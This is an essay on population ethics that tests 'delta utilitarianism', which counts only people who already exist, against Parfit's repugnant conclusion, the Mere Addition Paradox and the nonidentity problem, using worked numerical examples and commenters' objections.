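Suppose ten billion people each have a lifetime utility of 100, for a total of 1,000 billion. A population of more than 1,000 billion people, each with a lifetime utility of 1, has a higher total, so total utilitarianism ranks it above the first, although its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit named this result the repugnant conclusion. He states it for any population of at least ten billion very well-off people, and calls the smaller, happier population A and the much larger one Z.

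A commenter on PlatypusNinja's post pointed out that a government maximising total utility wouldn't necessarily make everyone miserable. As a country fills up, each new citizen lowers the others' average utility, and the total falls once those losses exceed what the newcomer gains. For example, if the average is 100 − n when there are n million people, the total peaks at 50 million people, with an average of 50. Parfit agrees that nobody with finite resources could maximise the total by creating Z, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. But he considers Z a fair test of a moral principle, since we can easily imagine such a life and a great many people living it.

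The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* cites philosophers who accept the conclusion, or who argue that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it, but it describes Parfit's reaction, that the conclusion is repugnant, as the dominant one.

PlatypusNinja claims that delta utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. This is correct if the choice is between staying at A and moving straight to Z. The utility of each person in A would fall from 100 to 1, and the newcomers' lives would add nothing to offset that loss.

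### Two steps that each pass

The claim fails if the government reaches that outcome in steps. Suppose ten people live at 100. In step one, the government can add ten people at 60, which would also raise the first ten to 101. In step two, it can bring everyone to 81. The table shows the score for each step, depending on whose gains and losses count.

| People counted | Step one | Step two | Both steps |
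|---|---|---|---|
| The first ten throughout | +10 | −200 | −190 |
| All twenty throughout | +610 | +10 | +620 |
| Those who exist at each decision | +10 | +10 | +20 |

Delta utilitarianism uses the last row. Step one passes because each of the first ten gains 1. By step two the newcomers exist, and the 210 points they gain outweigh the 200 that the first ten lose. The government approves both steps, and the first ten fall from 100 to 81 each. If it had evaluated both steps together at the start, it would have scored them at −190 and refused.

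The two entries add up to 20, but the group's total rises by 620, from 1,000 to 1,620. The missing 600 is the newcomers' well-being when they arrive, which is not included in either entry. It is a revaluation term like the one missing from Bob's logbook when he stopped liking stamps, except that here the function changes because the group's membership changes.

The government can repeat the process. Suppose each round doubles the population by adding newcomers at 60% of the current level, raises the existing people's level by 1, and then moves everyone to half a point above the average. A population at level x moves to 0.8x + 1, so 100 becomes 81, then about 66, then about 54. Every step passes. If nobody dies, ten rounds turn 10 people at level 100 into 10,240 people at about 15, and twenty rounds produce more than ten million at about 6. With smaller increases, the level can fall as close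 to zero as we like.

Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox has the same structure. He compares a population, A, with A+, which adds a second group whose lives are worth living but less good, without affecting anyone in the first group. He then compares A+ with B, where both groups have the same quality of life, below A's but above the average in A+. Many people believe that A+ is not worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that B is worse than A. These beliefs contradict each other, because if A+ is worse than B and B is worse than A, then A+ is worse than A.

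Parfit finds a partial way to stop the slide towards Z. Suppose a novelist and a poet are competing for a prize, and neither is worse than the other. A second poet who is slightly better than the first need not be better than the novelist, because we can compare poets with novelists only roughly. In the same way, C may be worse than A even if B is not worse than A and C is not worse than B.

This doesn't rescue delta utilitarianism, which counts step one as a definite improvement. To close the same gap, Parfit constructs a second version of the paradox, in which everybody in the original groups becomes better off when the extra people arrive. To resist this version, we would have to reject a later step, in which better-off people lose a little and as many worse-off people gain much more. Parfit calls a view that rejects such steps elitist, and thinks few of us would accept it in the actual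 world.

A defender could answer that delta utilitarianism is a rule for choosing actions and was never meant to rank populations. A comment on *repugnance and replacement*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction. We never choose between A and Z, only whether to switch from the one we are in, and each switch would affect different people. By the delta rule, the first ten should refuse to switch from 100 to the world of twenty people at 81. Once in that world, they should also refuse to switch back if that means removing the newcomers, who would lose 810 points so that the first ten could gain 190. Opposing both switches is not contradictory. But the government can still get from the first world to the second through step one, and under the rule it then can't return.

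### A planner who looks ahead

Suppose the government foresees step two. It still counts only the first ten people, since nobody else exists yet, but it knows that after step one it will count all twenty and level them. Taking step one therefore scores −190 and refusing scores 0, so it refuses.

This protects the first ten but rules out their favourite plan, which is to take step one and stop, giving each of them 101. The government rejects that plan because it doesn't trust itself to stop, so the first ten each miss out on one point and ten people with lives at 60 never exist. The government's plan is dynamically inconsistent in the same way as Alice's, when a second person joined her group between two choices. Adding the newcomers without levelling is the best plan at the outset but stops being the best as soon as they arrive.

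The government could pass a law against levelling before taking step one. Every later government would count twenty people and want to repeal the law, because levelling scores +10. If the law held, the newcomers would stay at 60 beside people at 101, under a rule that is supposed to count everyone who exists. The government could also decide to count only the first ten people forever. It would then be perfectly consistent, like Pitis's first-period dictatorship, but the newcomers would become a permanent lower caste.

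Refusing step one also makes the value of that step depend on what could happen next. If levelling were impossible, the same government would welcome the newcomers. Parfit considers a similar defence, that A+ is worse than A only if A+ could turn into B. He accepts that what someone ought to do may depend on what else they could do, but denies that these other options can affect how good two outcomes are. If A+ existed in the ninth century and never changed into B, it can't have been bad merely because it might have changed. The government may therefore be right to refuse step one as a policy, even though it can't say that the world with the newcomers would have been worse.

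PlatypusNinja suggests that repugnant conclusions result from failing to handle such inconsistency intelligently. The example supports this, but the rule that fails is delta utilitarianism itself, unless it includes guidance on how to plan.

### Children who don't exist yet

Another commenter objected with the case of a couple who are going to have a baby. There is a high risk that the baby will have a condition such as cystic fibrosis or spina bifida, but the couple can pay for a new technology that ensures it won't. Delta utilitarianism can justify paying something, because the parents will probably be happier with a healthier child, but the commenter thought that the amount would be too low.

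Suppose paying for the technology lowers the parents' utility by 10 points, having a healthier child raises it by 8, and good health raises the child's utility by 40. Before conception, the purchase scores −2 under the rule and is rejected. If the parents could buy the same benefit at the same price after the birth, the purchase would score +38.

The gap is smaller if utility measures what people want. Most parents want their child to be healthy for the child's own sake, and the rule counts that wish because the parents already exist. The rule offers much less protection to people nobody alive cares much about, such as those who will be born in three hundred years.

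The rule also ignores the future suffering of people whom a decision brings into existence. Parfit imagines a woman who knows that any child she has now will live for only a few years, in pain that nobody can wholly relieve. He says it would clearly be wrong to conceive this child, mostly because of what the child's life would be like. But if the woman slightly prefers to have a child and nobody else minds, conceiving the child is correct under delta utilitarianism. The child's pain counts in full after the birth, but that doesn't make the earlier decision wrong under the rule.

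Many philosophers share the intuition that seems to motivate the rule. The entry on the nonidentity problem calls it the person-affecting intuition, which Parfit expressed as "what is bad must be bad for someone". The entry also quotes Jan Narveson's remark that we are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". Delta utilitarianism goes further than either of them. A person-affecting view can count the harm our actions today do to a child who will certainly be born next year, but the delta rule can't, because the child doesn't exist yet.

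Person-affecting views have a difficulty of their own, the nonidentity problem. If your parents had conceived a child a month later, a different sperm and egg would have met, and you would never have existed. So a choice that changes the time of conception usually changes who is born. Parfit illustrates this with two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. The first tests pregnant women for a condition that would otherwise disable the child, and treats it. The second tests women who plan to conceive, and tells those with a similar but untreatable condition to wait two months until it has gone. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year will be born without a disability that 1,000 children would otherwise have had.

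If the government cancels the first programme, particular children will have a disability that it could have cured. If it cancels the second, the children born with the disability couldn't have been born without it, because waiting would have produced other children. As long as their lives are worth living, cancelling the second programme isn't worse for any of them. A person-affecting view therefore favours the first programme. Parfit judges the two equally worthwhile, since either would halve the number of people with the disability.

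Delta utilitarianism also ranks the two programmes equally, but for a bad reason. None of the children has been conceived at the time of the decision, so the theory gives them no weight, and the effects on parents are the same. If each programme cost taxpayers slightly more than the parents would gain, delta utilitarianism would favour cancelling both.

Parfit's example of using up natural resources is similar. People would live slightly better for about two centuries, and their successors would live much worse. The policy would change when people meet and have children, so hardly anyone alive in the distant future would have existed without it, and it is hard to explain on a person-affecting view what is wrong with it. Under the delta rule, the policy would be acceptable even if the same people would be born either way, whereas under ordinary person-affecting views it would then be wrong.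 In a posthumous article, Parfit (2017) discusses the principle that an act can't be wrong if it would be worse for no one, and points out that such principles imply that it would not be worse if there were no people.

The rule is hard to repair without bringing back the original problem. If the government counts everyone who will exist after its decision, by their own preferences, it has a reason to replace its citizens with creatures that are easy to satisfy, as a commenter who favoured the delta rule warned. If it counts being created as a benefit and adds up all the benefits, it is maximising the total again. Parfit wanted a "Theory X" that would explain what is wrong with depleting resources without implying that Z is better than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, revised in 2024, still treats this problem as unsolved.

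### Judging by the steps or by the destination

When every step of an argument seems acceptable but the result doesn't, we can trust either the steps or our reaction to the result. In the LessWrong post *Integral versus differential ethics*, Stuart Armstrong calls the first approach differential and the second integral. A differential reasoner accepts that adding happy people is good and that sharing happiness more fairly isn't bad, and so accepts the repugnant conclusion. An integral reasoner is sure the conclusion is wrong, and so rejects at least one of the steps, even without finding anything wrong with that step on its own.

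Armstrong leans towards integral reasoning here, and suspects that philosophers rely too much on differential reasoning because it is easier to take an idea apart than to consider it as a whole. In a second post, *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, he admits that the choice of which step to reject is fairly arbitrary, much like choosing the exact grain of sand at which a heap stops being a heap.

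A commenter on the second post proposes a less arbitrary solution, that the goodness of a population "isn't a state function". It depends on how the population came about as well as on how well off everyone is now. The commenter gives no formula, but we could subtract 4 points from the group's total for every point by which anyone has fallen below their starting level. Step one of the earlier example then scores 1,610, since nobody falls. Levelling the twenty people at 81 scores 1,620 − 4 × 190 = 860, which is less than the 1,000 the group had at the start, so the government takes step one and stops. Twenty people who had always lived at 81 would still score 1,620, since none of them fell.

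This history-dependent utility function blocks the slide without an arbitrary barrier, but only by protecting whatever came first. If the twenty had started at 81, it would also reject a move to 101 for half of them and 60 for the rest. It also doesn't block the repugnant conclusion itself. Parfit imagines a history in which only outcomes like Z ever occur, so nobody in Z is worse off than anyone who ever lives. With no falls to penalise, the formula ranks that history above one where ten billion people live at 100 throughout. Anyone who still thinks the Z history is worse needs a reason unrelated to how Z came about. Parfit also restates the paradox using complete futures of the human race, so including the past in the comparison doesn't resolve it.

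Someone else in the same thread disagreed that disliking a conclusion obliges us to find a step to reject. If our verdicts on the steps conflict with our verdict on the whole, we have made at least one mistake, but the conflict doesn't show where, and we could be wrong about both. We are bad at imagining large numbers and may misjudge a tiny change repeated a trillion times. They suggested putting numbers on each step to find where the totals become inconsistent. Someone replied that these are values, so there may be no correct figure to find, and choosing the numbers already means choosing which values to keep.

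A commenter on the first post doubted that the two methods differ much. If an argument uses N premises and rules to reach one unwelcome conclusion, there are N + 1 things we could give up, and N of those choices would make us integral reasoners. With three premises and the rule that "not worse than" is transitive, four of the five choices would do so. This shows how easily the label applies, but it doesn't help us identify which belief is false.

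In the example with twenty people, putting numbers on the steps locates the mismatch. The calculations are correct, but the rule counts ten people at step one and twenty at step two. Counting the same people at both steps removes the conflict. If we count only the first ten, step two fails at −200 and they stay near 100. If we count all twenty, both steps pass, and so does a direct move from ten people at 100 to twenty at 81. Both ways of counting are arithmetically consistent, so the government can't use arithmetic alone to decide whom to count.
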